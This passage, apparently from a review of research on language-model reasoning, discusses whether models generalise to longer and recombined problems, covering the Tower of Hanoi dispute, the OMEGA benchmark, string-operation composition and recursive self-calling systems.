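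A language model's score on a length test means little unless the researcher reports whether the model could write out its steps. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 64% before fine-tuning, 79% after fine-tuning with written steps and 19% after fine-tuning to answer directly.

### The dispute over long puzzles

Reasoning models write long chains of thought, but they can still fail on long problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested them on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

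The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to list every move. In each puzzle, accuracy fell almost to zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

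Critics suspected that the models had run out of room for their answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although the paper describes the test as preliminary. It also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move takes only a simple decision.

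Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models typically made their first wrong move long before reaching any output limit, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. They also dropped the largest versions of two puzzles, including River Crossing with six or more pairs of people, which needs a boat that holds four people instead of three. These replies address the output limit fairly well.

The Tower of Hanoi experiments by Shojaee and colleagues control less well for accumulated errors. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves required, so a model that makes a mistake on 1% of moves would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 8% with eight. Accuracy can therefore appear to collapse even when the error rate per move is constant. Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 did no better when it always chose its most probable next token, but a model can make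 mistakes without any randomness.

Their better evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move in both cases. However, with 25 attempts at each size, some of the difference could be chance.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solves the puzzle in stages, so it never has to write a long answer at once. The model should then do well at any puzzle size if only the output limit was holding it back, but should still fail if it applies the rules wrongly.

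Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi and listing the moves test different abilities. A program that works for any number of disks expresses a rule with no upper limit, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by a productive competence. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so a model may have memorised the program. A variant with no published solution would be a better test. Listing the moves tests whether a model can apply the rule repeatedly, and these models could not do so reliably even when the list was well within their output limit.

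We also can't compare results between puzzles without knowing the training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, usually within a few moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If they are right, an 11-move River Crossing solution could be further beyond the training data than a 31-move Tower of Hanoi solution.

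### Harder problems and combined skills

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025) tests harder versions of one skill separately from combinations of two skills. For harder versions, a model might train on counting rectangles inside an octagon and then face a 12-sided figure. For combinations, it might train on greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials, then have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems for each test.

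Training on the two easiest levels usually improved accuracy on the next level, but by varying amounts. In logic puzzles, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 points on the trained levels and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points on the trained levels and 8 points on harder problems. For greatest common divisors, accuracy on level five stayed at 3% even after training on levels one to four.

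Training improved accuracy much less on problems that combined two trained skills. Accuracy on one geometry skill rose by almost 70 points, from 13%, but most combinations gained a few points at best. The pair of common divisors and polynomial roots gained nothing, and the two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points.

OMEGA's results don't show that reinforcement learning improves productivity but not systematicity. OMEGA's levels often don't measure the number of steps; for common divisors, the level depends on the size of the answer. Its combinations also require more than systematicity, because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that a model can't solve by applying one skill after the other. The model has to discover how the skills fit together, as in TranSGrid.

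OMEGA also provides evidence about why models do worse on longer problems. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix-rank problems, which a standard procedure solves. As the matrices grew, the share of the model's reasoning devoted to calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and guesses took its place. The remaining calculations became more accurate. The model was therefore abandoning the procedure, not just making more slips because the procedure was longer.

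Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, suggest why OMEGA's model might have learned two skills without learning to combine them. Their tasks nest 24 string operations, with ten ways of passing results between them. A model trains first on worked solutions with three operations, then by reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final string.

| Training | Accuracy on new combinations of four operations |
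|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 4.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on single operations | 14.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on three operations | 42.6% |

The model thus learned to combine operations mainly by practising other combinations. Reinforcement learning on groups of three operations also raised accuracy on single operations by 44 points, although the model had never trained on them alone. It seems to have learned the single operations from the combinations, which is roughly what having constituents involves.

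The four-operation test varies length and combination together, but Kong and colleagues also report results on new combinations of three operations, the trained length. In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these new combinations from 22% to 55%, and on familiar ones from 83% to 98%. At least in this task, then, reinforcement learning improved recombination at the trained length.

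Kong and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those for strings of Greek letters. When they removed a third of the operations from reinforcement learning and restored them only as single operations, the model did not do well on deeper problems that used them. Qwen3-4B did much better after practising an operation only by itself. One possible reason is that Qwen3-4B learned from correct written steps in a fixed format, whereas Kong and colleagues' model got no feedback on its steps during reinforcement learning. Any claim about whether models can recombine isolated skills should therefore specify how the models were trained.

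### Models that call copies of themselves

A chain of thought keeps everything in one growing text. Zhang and colleagues study an alternative called the Recursive Language Model, which stores a long input outside the model. The main model writes a program that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. Each copy receives only a short problem, however long the whole input is.

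Qwen3-30B was trained by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested on versions two to 64 times longer, with one task going from 32,000 tokens to 256,000. The recursive system, which combines the model with a surrounding program, scored about as well on the long versions as it had in training. Without the program, the same model learned the short versions at least as well in many cases but did much worse on the long ones.

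Training also helped with tasks on new subjects that had a similar solution. A system trained to compare writing styles got better at comparing mathematics problems, and one trained to classify questions got better at classifying spam. The second result doesn't test recombination alone, because the spam task was also about four times as long.

Transfer was weaker on eight harder benchmarks that did not share the structure of the training tasks. Training on the short tasks raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5. The system had learned particular ways of dividing a problem rather than a general ability to do so.

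Another experiment tested whether the system could combine the solutions it had learned. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks that a specially trained version solved 97.5% of the time and arranged them in sequences of four, so that reaching each new task required the correct answer to the one before. If length had no effect on accuracy, the system should solve all four about 90% of the time. It did so 55% of the time when it worked through them in one text, and 78% after training to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy. Suggesting this method in the prompt without the training lowered the score to 47%.

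The copies recovered much of the accuracy that the system lost by keeping four tasks in one text. But much of the productivity here comes from the surrounding program, which can run a loop ten times or ten thousand without any change to the model. A length test of the whole system therefore provides little evidence about the network inside it. This setup could still make the two abilities easier to separate, because a researcher could keep every call short and vary only which operations the system has to combine.

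The computer-checked proofs that AI systems found in autumn 2026 also come from systems with several parts. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that such a system can produce very long chains of correct reasoning, so AI in general is not limited to short ones. It does not show how reliable a single model is, because the agents could discard failed attempts and the checker could catch their mistakes. It also does not show productivity in the strict sense, because nobody outside the company knows how long the proofs in the training data were. A new proof must combine known ideas in a new way, which is some evidence of recombination, but a single success cannot establish systematicity because it leaves the related combinations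 untested.
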